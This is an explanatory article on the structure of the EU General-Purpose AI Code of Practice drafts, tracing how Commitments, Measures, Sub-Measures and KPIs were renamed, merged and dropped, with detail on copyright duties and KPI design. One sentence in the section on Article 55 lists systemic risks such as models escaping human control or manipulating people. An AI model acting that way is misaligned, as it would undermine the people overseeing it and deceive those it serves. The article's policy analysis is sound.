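# Commitments, Measures and Sub-measures: how the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice were structured

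## What the Code is and how it was drafted

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. ChatGPT runs on such models, and Google and Mistral make others. The Code sets out how these developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025.

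Three public drafts preceded the final Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Each arranged the duties in levels, from broad promises to specific steps, and the experts changed the levels between drafts. Without knowing the Code's legal basis and who helped write it, it is hard to judge whether those changes were editorial or the result of bargaining.

### The duties in the AI Act

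Article 53 of the Act applies to every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give information to "downstream providers", the firms that build the model into their own AI systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

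The Code covers the first three of these duties. The AI Office itself wrote the template for the training summary, which is separate from the Code, and every provider has to fill it in, whether or not it is a Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code). Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

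Article 55 deals with systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: models that help someone cause a chemical, biological or nuclear disaster or mount cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and models that manipulate people or endanger their fundamental rights. Only a few providers make models this advanced. They must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

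Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify which tests are good enough or who inside the company is responsible for the result. Legislators left such detail to codes of practice under Article 56, as an interim solution until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. They also added the threat that the Commission could write common rules of its own if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025.

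The documentation duty illustrates how the Code fills the gaps, in part by setting two time periods that Article 53 does not contain. In the final text, which the European Commission published as *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Signatories undertake to record a set list of facts about each model, for which the Code supplies a form. They also undertake to keep superseded versions until ten years after the model went on the market. If a downstream provider asks for further information that it needs, Signatories must supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

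### What a signature does in law

A Signatory may point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission promises Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. It may also treat those commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. A provider that does not sign must show other adequate means of compliance and can expect more requests for information. In practice, the Commission accepts signatures to single chapters of the Code. A provider that leaves a chapter out loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

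The Code's stated objectives recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a provider followed the Code fully and still did not comply with Article 55. By contrast, a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start from the assumption that a company following the standard obeys the law. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption.

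The same amendment settled how a code acquires this limited effect. The original Article 56 offered two routes. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, could assess a code as adequate, or the Commission could approve it by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. It was unclear which of these counted as the approval providers could rely on. The Commission and the Board took the first route and published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025. The amendment abolished the second route. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council stated in the recitals that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. The Commission now makes that assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

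As of December 2026, the Code remains voluntary, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with duties that the AI Office can now enforce. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Office's enforcement powers started only on 2 August 2026. During the year between, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still regards as its first tool. If they fail, it can request information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market, as the European Commission explained in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

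The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Disagreements over what a provider has to do, which were about wording while the experts were drafting the Code, can now end in a fine.

### The Chairs and the working groups

The AI Office organised the drafting but left the writing to independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs ("the Chairs") of four working groups. The first group covered transparency and copyright, the subjects of Article 53. The other three divided up Article 55, with one covering the identification and assessment of systemic risk, one the technical means of reducing it, and one the provider's internal governance. The Chairs worked unpaid and signed a confidentiality declaration that binds them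 until July 2030. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers.

The Office had planned to name one chair to coordinate across the groups but did not do so. As a result, transparency and copyright were separated early on, and the final Code consists of three "separately authored chapters". The third, Safety and Security, covers all of Article 55.

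The Chairs had more freedom than the people who draft most EU technical rules. European standards bodies work by consensus, but the Chairs could keep a rule that most participants disliked. The AI Office gave them legal advice and worked with them throughout. There was no formal vote on any draft. A change between two drafts is therefore evidence of what the Chairs decided, but only indirect evidence of who persuaded them.

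### The drafting cycle

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited interested parties to take part and opened a public consultation, which closed on 18 September. It drew 427 submissions by one count, though the Commission has also reported more than 430. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September. The Chairs then wrote a first draft from the consultation responses and a workshop with model providers on 23 October.

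From there the process ran in rounds:

1. The Chairs wrote a draft and the Commission published it.
2. Participants commented in writing, through an online survey or platform, and orally in working group meetings, where they could also question the Chairs.
3. Providers met the Chairs in separate workshops.
4. The Chairs reported to the AI Board, where Member States sit, and to a working group of the European Parliament.
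5. The Chairs redrafted.

After the last round, the Commission and the Member States assessed the finished text.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

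The early schedule was tight. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and the working groups and the plenary all met during that time. The Chairs received 354 written submissions (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). They had three weeks between the close of comments and the publication of the second draft, and in that time the text grew from 36 pages to 66. The comment period on the second draft was longer but ran across Christmas and New Year.

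The later rounds took longer. The third draft came eight weeks after comments closed on the second, and the final text came more than fourteen weeks after comments closed on the third. Written and oral exchanges continued during those last months, but the Commission published no further draft, so the public record is thinnest for the stage when the wording became final.

Provider workshops were part of the design from the beginning. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified them by saying that providers are the Code's main addressees. Article 56 makes a similar distinction, under which the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops on the first draft with all plenary participants. Other groups still complained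 of unequal access, and for the third round the Chairs planned extra workshops with civil society organisations and downstream industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### The missed deadline

The AI Act required a code by 2 May 2025, but none was ready by then, and explanations for the delay differ. The AI Office cited a need to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", as quoted in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by STM, an association of academic publishers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (2025), wrote that the Commission wanted to align the Code with its forthcoming guidelines on general-purpose models and to get the major AI companies on board at a time of pressure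 from the US government. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported that the delay came amid wide criticism and intense lobbying by large technology companies. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, blamed the delay on months of debate over proposals that he said went beyond the agreed scope of the Act.

These accounts are compatible, and the dates lend some support to more than one. The Commission published its guidelines within eight days of the Code, which fits the wish to align them. Lobbying over the third draft cannot explain the whole delay, because that draft was already late when the Commission released it on 11 March, having expected to do so in the week of 17 February.

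In early July 2025, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Board was still discussing when to implement the Code, "with the end of 2025 being considered", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025). The final text appeared a week later. The practical deadline was 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply and the Commission gained the option of imposing common rules. The favourable assessments came one day earlier.

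### Commitments, Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs

The vocabulary of the drafts comes from the Act. Article 56(4), as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), provides for codes that contain "commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate". The words "or" and "as appropriate" let the Chairs decide how many levels to use, and they chose differently in each draft.

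From the second draft on, the top level is the Commitment, a general promise that corresponds to an obligation in the Act. Measures are the specific steps that carry out a Commitment. The first draft had no Commitments, so Measures were its top level, and the specific steps that satisfied a Measure were called Sub-Measures. A key performance indicator (KPI) was a piece of evidence or a number for tracking whether a provider had fulfilled a Measure.

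Commitment 8 of the final Safety and Security chapter illustrates the two levels that remained, Commitments and Measures. It covers who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, the provider defines and allocates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, it gives the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and under Measure 8.3, it promotes a healthy risk culture. The final text contains no KPIs, but one for Measure 8.2 might have been the number of staff in those roles.

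Even a Measure can leave a lot unspecified. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on this Commitment alone, provides a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The report was published in October 2026, more than a year after providers began signing the Code.

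## How the levels changed from draft to draft

The Chairs changed the system of levels twice, and the number of provisions changed each time. Between November and December 2024, they renamed Measures as Commitments and most Sub-Measures as Measures. In March 2025 they removed KPIs, leaving Commitments and Measures as the two levels of the final text.

| Text | Levels | Top level | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
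| First draft | Measures, Sub-Measures, KPIs | 22 Measures | 57 Sub-Measures |
| Second draft | Commitments, Measures, KPIs | 21 Commitments | 65 Measures |
| Third draft | Commitments, Measures | 18 Commitments | 3 Measures on transparency, 6 on copyright, others on safety and security |
| Final text | Commitments, Measures | 12 Commitments | 40 Measures |

In the final text, transparency has one Commitment with three Measures, copyright has one Commitment with five Measures, and safety and security has ten Commitments with 32 Measures. These counts include only provisions with their own label and number.

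In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote that the commitments in the Code follow "a descending hierarchy of Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs", using "commitments" as an ordinary word for everything a Signatory promises. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, described the same three levels. The second draft introduced "Commitment" as a label and dropped "Sub-Measure". The phrase "Commitments, Measures and Sub-measures" therefore combines labels from two different texts, and none of the three drafts sets out that hierarchy.

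### How Sub-Measures became Measures

Between the two drafts of 2024, the lower level kept its role but was renamed from Sub-Measures to Measures. The first draft introduces a set of Sub-Measures with the words "In order to satisfy Measure 3". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, introduces a set of Measures with "In order to satisfy Commitment 4". The Chairs confirmed some of the matches between the drafts in explanatory boxes, noting for example that Commitment 4 had been Measure 7.

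The verbs changed along with the labels. In the first draft, Signatories "commit" to a Measure but "will" do what a Sub-Measure describes. In the second draft, the Chairs mostly wrote "commit" at both levels, so the detailed steps read as separate promises. This probably made little practical difference, because a Signatory accepts both levels anyway. The third draft returned to "will" in the copyright Measures but kept "commit" in the transparency Measures.

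The number of top-level items fell only from 22 to 21, but the Chairs made several changes to them. They merged two Measures on documentation into one Commitment and three on copyright into another. They also split a Measure on risk mitigation into separate Commitments on safety and security, and added a Commitment on risk evaluation, the step in which a provider compares its risk estimates with limits it set in advance.

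Not every Sub-Measure moved up exactly one level. Sub-Measure 12.2, a single paragraph on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft, became Commitment 12, with seven Measures. The Chairs merged Sub-Measures 15.1 and 15.2, on responsibility for systemic risk among executives and on the board, into the text and KPIs of Commitment 14. They explained that they wanted wording that would also suit companies without a distinct board and executive.

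### The copyright rules in four texts

The copyright rules rest on a 2019 EU directive that lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. A common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file on a website with instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically.

The table shows where each duty appears in each draft. Numbers refer to Sub-Measures in the first draft and to Measures in later drafts. "Encouraged" marks a step that is optional for Signatories.

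| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy | 3.1 | 2.1 | I.2.1 | 1.1 |
| Publish a summary of the policy | general wording in Measure 5 | 2.2 | I.2.1, encouraged | 1.1, encouraged |
| Check datasets from third parties | 3.2 | 2.3 | I.2.4, narrowed | deleted |
| Have lawful access to works | text of Measure 4 | 2.4 | I.2.2, narrowed | 1.2 |
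| Avoid piracy websites | 4.5 | 2.5 | I.2.2 | 1.2 |
| Obey robots.txt | 4.1 | 2.6 | I.2.3 | 1.3 |
| Keep opted-out content findable in search | 4.2 | 2.6, encouraged | I.2.3, encouraged | 1.3, encouraged |
| Obey other machine-readable opt-outs | 4.3 | 2.7 | I.2.3 | 1.3 |
| Join talks on opt-out standards | 4.4 | 2.7, encouraged | I.2.3, encouraged | 1.3, encouraged |
| Give information on crawlers and opt-outs | 5.1, 5.2 | 2.8 | I.2.3, softened | 1.3 |
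| Reduce infringing output | 3.3 | 2.9, 2.10 | I.2.5, softened | 1.4 |
| Offer a contact point and take complaints | 5.3, encouraged | 2.11 | I.2.6 | 1.5 |
| Document data sources and permissions | 5.4 | moved to transparency | transparency | transparency |

The 12 Sub-Measures in the first draft became 11 Measures in the second, but they did not correspond one to one. Three pairs of Sub-Measures merged, while Sub-Measure 3.3, on infringing output, split in two. Two of the new Measures came from the introductory wording of old Measures 4 and 5. Part of Sub-Measure 5.4 moved to the table of facts that providers record under Commitment 1.

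The second draft weakened some duties and strengthened others. Under the first draft, a provider that also ran a search engine had to make sure that opting out of crawling did not make a website harder to find. The second draft only encouraged this, but it required Signatories to appoint a contact point for rightsholders, which had been optional.

The largest fall came next, from 11 Measures to six. In the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) listed which old Measures went into each new one. All 11 have a successor in their list, so the reduction came entirely from merging. The European Commission accordingly described the section as the core measures of the second draft in a simpler and clearer form.

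Some duties became weaker during the merging. Measure 2.2 required Signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the merged Measure I.2.1 only encourages it. Measure 2.8 required them to publish the names of their crawlers and how they comply with opt-outs. Under Measure I.2.3, they take "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain this information, with publication given as one example. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) criticised both changes as a retreat on transparency.

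In the second draft, Signatories promised to make reasonable efforts to ensure that they had lawful access to protected works. The third draft replaced this with a promise not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls. A rightsholder could see this as a loss, since a work can be made available unlawfully with no barrier protecting it. COMMUNIA welcomed the change because the older wording risked creating a second, conflicting meaning of "lawful" in EU copyright law.

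The rules on output also became narrower. Signatories had promised "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. Measure I.2.5 instead required "reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement. It also exempted open-source models from the rule that a provider must prohibit infringing uses in its terms. The complaints procedure remained, but rightsholders could now use it to complain that a Signatory had broken its promises under the copyright section, rather than about the unauthorised use of their works in training.

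Only one copyright duty from the first draft has no successor in the final text. The first draft required Signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting with a third party for a dataset. The second draft was stricter, requiring them to seek assurances about the dataset's copyright status and, if these were insufficient, to examine random samples. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that had gathered the data obeyed robots.txt. The Chairs then deleted the Measure, reducing the number of copyright Measures from six to five.

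Other wording became firmer between the third draft and the final text. Signatories now promise technical safeguards against infringing output, rather than reasonable efforts against memorisation. The duty to obey opt-outs other than robots.txt is no longer limited to "best efforts", and providers of open-source models must alert users that infringing uses are prohibited. The number of Measures fell from 11 to five mostly through merging, while some requirements became stricter, so it is a poor guide to how demanding the rules were.

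### Where the scheme was uneven

In the second draft, eight of the 21 Commitments have no labelled Measures. They are Commitments 3 (the taxonomy, or classified list, of systemic risks), 7 (risk identification), 9 (risk evaluation), 14 (responsibility for risk), 15 (assessment of the provider's Framework, its written risk policy), 17 (serious incidents), 18 (whistleblowing) and 21 (public transparency).

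Some of these Commitments are very detailed. Commitment 17 lists eight things to include in an incident report and requires Signatories to keep their records for at least 12 months. This is all in running text, so a participant objecting to the 12 months could not cite a Measure. In the final text, the Chairs divided incident reporting into four Measures, including one on how long to keep records.

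In the second draft, Commitment 3, the taxonomy, has four numbered subsections without a label. The Chairs cited its list of selected risks as "Measure 3.2" in one place and as "Section 3.2" in Commitment 7. Counting the four subsections as Measures would raise the draft's total from 65 to 69. The last subsection, on the sources of risk, is divided into 3.4.1, 3.4.2 and 3.4.3. This is the only place where the second draft has something like Sub-Measures, though it doesn't use the name.

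Some cross-references pointed to provisions that did not exist. Under Commitment 5, the Chairs referred to Measure 9.3 for scientific rigour and Measure 9.8 for sharing details of evaluations, but Commitment 9 has no Measures. The matching provisions are Measures 10.3 and 10.8, so the Chairs probably inserted a Commitment late and missed these references. The transparency form in the third draft still cites "Measure 1.1", which had been renumbered I.1.1.

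Much of this was due to haste. The Chairs wrote in their opening statement that they had spent their time refining provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together", and warned that a missing level did not reflect a final decision. Commitment 14 is an exception, because the Chairs removed its lower level on purpose.

### Fewer Commitments, in separate documents

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues reduced the Commitments from 21 to 18, with two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. Three subjects no longer had their own Commitments. The risk taxonomy became supporting material for risk identification, evidence collection became part of risk analysis, and decisions on whether to develop or release a model became part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

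The final text combined the 16 safety Commitments into ten. Most subjects that no longer have their own Commitment became Measures. Assessing whether the Framework is adequate is now part of updating it. Notifications to the AI Office are split between the Measures on the Framework and those on the Model Report, which records how a provider applied the Framework to one model. Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, now includes protection for workers who report risks. Commitment 10 covers both documentation and public transparency.

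The layout changed along with the levels. The first two drafts were single documents that placed each Commitment or Measure directly above its details. For the third draft, the Chairs put all 18 Commitments in one short document and the Measures in separate ones for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The final Code keeps these three topics as separate chapters, which made it practical for providers to sign only some of them.

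It also became easier to see who was responsible for each part of the text. All thirteen Chairs signed the opening statements of the first two drafts. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver and Bommasani signed an introductory note to the transparency section alone, and Peukert and Castets-Renard signed one for the copyright section. The cover of the final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), names the other nine.

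### Where the detail went

Much of the detail remained but moved out of the numbered provisions. The clearest case is the documentation that providers keep about each model. The first two drafts set out the required facts in a long table. In the third, the Chairs turned the table into the Model Documentation Form, with boxes to tick, eight ranges for a model's size and recommended lengths of 20 to 300 words for many answers. The form also marks who may receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

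The transparency section has only three Measures, so most changes to what a provider has to record are visible only in Oliver and Bommasani's form. The second draft's table covered the location of the hardware used in training, the estimated emissions, and the organisations that employ people to label training data. The form has no fields for these. The first two drafts also had an appendix with ten elements that an acceptable use policy had to contain. On the form, a provider can link to its policy or state that it has none.

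Appendices became more important in the safety rules. The list of systemic risks moved to an appendix in the third draft and stayed there in the final text. CDT, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks left out discrimination, which had been on the second draft's list, and harm to privacy, which had not. The final safety chapter also has appendices on model evaluations and security. These contain much of what the second draft had spread over twelve Measures on evidence and seven on security. They also contain the rules on independent external evaluators, which had a separate Commitment until the final text.

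Definitions moved to a glossary. In the second draft, the Chairs defined terms inside the Measures that used them, and Measure 11.2 did little more than explain "state-of-the-art" mitigations. The final safety chapter defines that term in its glossary instead, which reduces the number of Measures by one without removing a duty.

Other material went into the recitals, the introductory statements that guide how to read the provisions. In the second draft, small and medium-sized companies did not have to let rightsholders lodge complaints. Peukert and Castets-Renard replaced this exemption with a recital that compliance should be proportionate to a provider's size. Small companies would have to argue from that principle instead of relying on a definite exemption.

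Some questions were moved out of the Code altogether. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that its guidelines might be a better place for parts of the taxonomy, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign. The Chairs also left it to the Office to clarify when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. They put their proposals for keeping the Code up to date in an appendix of the third draft, as recommendations to the Office. These proposals fit neither level, since they bind no Signatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the proposal for regular updates, with faster ones in emergencies.

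### The cost of renumbering

Some provisions had a different number in each draft and in the final Code. The Framework was Measure 7, then Commitment 4, then Commitment II.1, and is now Commitment 1 of the safety chapter. Public transparency about systemic risk went from Measure 22 to Commitment 21 to Commitment II.16, and is now Measure 10.2.

This made it harder for participants to check what happened to their comments. The official survey on the first draft, which COMMUNIA published as *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice!* (2024), asked for an opinion on each section, Measure and Sub-Measure. Three weeks after the survey closed, the second draft replaced all of their numbers. The Chairs gave some of the old numbers in their explanatory boxes, and Peukert and Castets-Renard did so for copyright in the next round, but the third draft's list of Commitments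 does not match new numbers to old ones.

Outside groups that built on a draft had to redo their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample framework for a fictional developer, mainly on the third draft. After the final text came out, METR (2025) issued a new version, dated 13 August 2025, based on the safety chapter.

The third draft's prefixes gave every provision a unique number, but each chapter of the final Code starts again from Commitment 1. "Measure 1.1" can therefore refer to writing the model documentation, adopting a copyright policy or creating a Framework, depending on the chapter.

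## Performance indicators: why they were added and dropped

Key performance indicators (KPIs) were the only level that the Chairs removed rather than renamed. The Chairs announced KPIs in November 2024, wrote 65 in December and deleted them all in March 2025.

### What the indicators were for

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs suggested using several KPIs as evidence of compliance for each severe risk, so that a provider would have to reduce the risk or show that it was extremely unlikely to occur.

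The Chairs also sketched an "if-then" rule. If a model has capability X, the provider must have mitigations Y in place, "guided by Z KPIs". For example, X could be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, Y a filter that blocks such requests, and Z the share of requests that get past the filter. The first draft did not specify any KPIs, which the Chairs attributed to lack of time.

They did set standards for future KPIs, which should be specific and hard to circumvent, and should avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", meaning numbers that stand in for what the regulator wants to know. The AI Office would watch for KPIs that providers could get around.

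The idea also had support beyond the Chairs. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that wanted the Code to focus on promoting AI innovation, set out its proposals in a table with a column for KPIs.

### The 65 indicators of the second draft

The KPIs in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* fall into three kinds.

| What the KPI checks | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
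| A document, role or procedure exists, sometimes by a deadline | 34 | 2.1.1: a single document sets out the copyright policy |
| A percentage or count, nearly always with a target | 26 | 10.3.2: other parties or the provider have reproduced 50% of top-tier evaluations |
| An assessment has a good result, or the provider has fixed its problems | 5 | 15.2: assessments "yield a positive result" |

Sixteen KPIs concern copyright, all of the first kind. The other 49 apply only to models with systemic risk and are labelled "potential". The Chairs called the KPIs preliminary and asked participants for feedback on them in particular. They did not explain how they had chosen the targets or what would happen if a provider missed one.

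Ten of the 21 Commitments have no KPIs, including those on the documentation all providers must keep, reporting serious incidents, and deciding whether to release a model. Commitment 11, on safety mitigations, also has none, although the "if-then" rule needed KPIs there. A KPI on how often a filter fails would have belonged under it.

The nearest substitute was KPI 4.3.1, which measured the percentage of risk tiers (levels of risk that a provider defines in advance) for which the provider had described mitigations or stated that none existed yet. A provider could therefore reach the 100% target while stating that it had no mitigations for the highest tier. A separate Measure required providers to set conditions for halting development, but no KPI tracked whether they did so.

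By contrast, Commitment 10, on collecting evidence about risks, has 16 KPIs, all numerical. The Chairs' KPIs measured how thoroughly a provider tested its model but barely measured how well its safeguards worked.

Some KPIs went further than the provisions they were supposed to track. Commitment 15 let a provider's own staff assess its Framework, but KPI 15.4 was a positive assessment from an external auditor. Measure 10.11 only encouraged providers to make their evaluations useful for forecasting, but its KPI set a target of 10%. For larger companies, the requirement to appoint a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent appeared only in KPI 14.1. Deleting the KPIs therefore removed some expectations of providers, as well as a way to measure whether providers met them.

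Seven of the 16 KPIs on copyright did not apply to small and medium-sized companies, and four of the numerical ones set a target of zero for these companies.

### Meeting a target without reducing risk

KPI 10.4.1 concerns elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, so that tests do not underestimate it. The target was for the provider's engineering hours on elicitation for the highest risk tiers to reach 75% of the hours spent on its largest non-safety project. If that project took 20,000 hours, elicitation would need 15,000. The provider could halve the requirement by splitting the project into two equal parts, without testing more thoroughly.

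The wording also did not make clear whether to count all hours on the comparison project or only those spent on elicitation, which could be a small fraction of the total. Measure 10.4 suggests the narrower reading. Either way, the figure would tell the AI Office something useful, since a provider that reported 5% would have to explain why it put so little effort into its most important safety tests.

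KPI 10.7.1 called for 10% of research hours to go to exploratory safety research, such as open-ended attempts to find unexpected behaviour. Much ordinary research on how models behave could fit that description, so a provider might reach 10% by relabelling existing work. If the provider kept its definitions constant, the AI Office could still see whether safety research was growing or shrinking relative to its other research. The target was 0% for small companies and for providers that release only open-source models, so even a large company could meet it without doing any exploratory safety research if all its models were open-source.

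Under KPI 10.2.1, 80% of the evaluations that a provider used for the highest risk tier had to be state of the art. If only six out of ten were (60%), the provider could meet the target by dropping three of the weaker ones from its Model Report. That would raise the share to six out of seven (86%) but give the AI Office less evidence.

The Chairs defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. Without a survey of researchers, each provider would have to make that judgement itself. The AI Office would at least find out which tests the provider considered good enough, and could challenge the choice.

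KPI 15.2 had a different problem, because it required assessments of the Framework to "yield a positive result" even though the Chairs explained that the assessments were meant to help Signatories find out where their practices were insufficient. A provider could miss the target by looking hard and finding a flaw, or meet it by asking its staff for a lenient review. The AI Office would therefore learn little from a positive result, though a negative one would be informative. KPI 15.3 was better designed, because it rewarded providers for fixing the problems they found.

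The KPIs that required documentation were the easiest to meet. For KPI 2.9.1, a provider had to document what it did to prevent overfitting, the cause of output that copies protected works. It could describe a technique that did not work and still comply. The AI Office would then know which technique to ask about, but it would need to test the model's output to see whether the problem persisted.

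A few KPIs measured something closer to the risk itself. KPI 12.6.1 measured the percentage of copies of a model's unreleased weights that had the required security protections, with a target of 100%. Because a thief needs only one copy, any lower figure would indicate a weakness. Even this KPI was reliable only if the provider knew about every copy.

### The Disinformation Code as a model

In both 2024 drafts, the Chairs listed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation among their sources. Online platforms, advertising bodies and others signed a strengthened version of that code in 2022, which has 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories describe what they have done in "qualitative reporting elements" and supply figures for "service level indicators", such as the number of fake accounts they removed. These figures are often broken down by Member State.

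This arrangement resembles the Commitments, Measures and KPIs of the second draft, but the service level indicators generally have no targets. A platform reports how many accounts it removed, and readers decide whether the number is good. The Chairs attached targets to nearly all of their numerical KPIs.

The two codes also had different purposes. *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (2025) credits the 2022 code with showing that codes could become more robust instruments, but considers codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to be a closer precedent for the AI Code because companies use them to demonstrate compliance with legal obligations. When a code is used this way, a target can easily become a legal threshold. A provider that reported 74% against a target of 75% would have reason to worry about enforcement, even if the Chairs had intended the target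 as a guide.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeats the sentence about the Chairs' sources almost word for word but leaves out the Disinformation Code. The Chairs did not explain the omission, but it is consistent with their decision to drop KPIs.

### What replaced the indicators

The Chairs wrote that the third draft "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and that stakeholders should not expect KPIs in the final text. They gave no reason there, but elsewhere in their opening statement they said they had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the Code. The European Commission attributed the draft's improvements to feedback on the previous version, which had drawn 336 written submissions. Either could explain the removal, but neither is specific to KPIs.

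Six Commitments in the third draft deal broadly with reporting. Signatories report on each model (II.8), assess their own Framework (II.9), report serious incidents (II.12), notify the AI Office about their models and their implementation of the Code (II.14), keep documentation (II.15) and publish some information (II.16). The second draft already had a Commitment on each of these subjects, so the third draft sharpened them through changes in wording.

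Two of the changes extended what the AI Office would receive. The old Commitment on Model Reports covered how a provider applied its Framework, while II.8 covers how the provider implements the Code more generally. Under II.14, Signatories also promise to regularly notify the Office how they are implementing all Commitments and Measures. The previous version covered only particular items, such as new models and updated Frameworks, though it already included the promise to answer follow-up questions, in interviews if necessary.

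Public reporting requirements became weaker. Under the second draft, Signatories had to publish at least their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents, with some information redacted. Three KPIs added deadlines, such as publishing a Model Report within five days of the model's release. Commitment II.16 instead requires publication only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaves the conditions to a Measure.

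The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements". Journalists, researchers and competitors can see only what a provider publishes, so checking compliance with the replacement duties falls mainly to the AI Office.

The KPIs would have given outsiders little additional information. Anyone could have checked whether a provider's website had a summary of its copyright policy, but the Chairs did not require providers to publish their engineering hours or the quality of their evaluations. The AI Office lost more when the KPIs were dropped, because it would have received the same types of figures from every provider. It can still ask for figures, but companies may calculate them differently.

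### The dispute over fixed numbers

Two large providers filed their objections to the second draft in the Lobbyregister (2025), the German parliament's lobbying register. In its paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google Germany argued that the KPIs "set perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety", and that staff would have to write reports instead of working on safety. It did not specify which KPIs. Its recommendation is missing a verb, but seems to be that KPIs should set the goals of safety and transparency without prescribing how to reach them.

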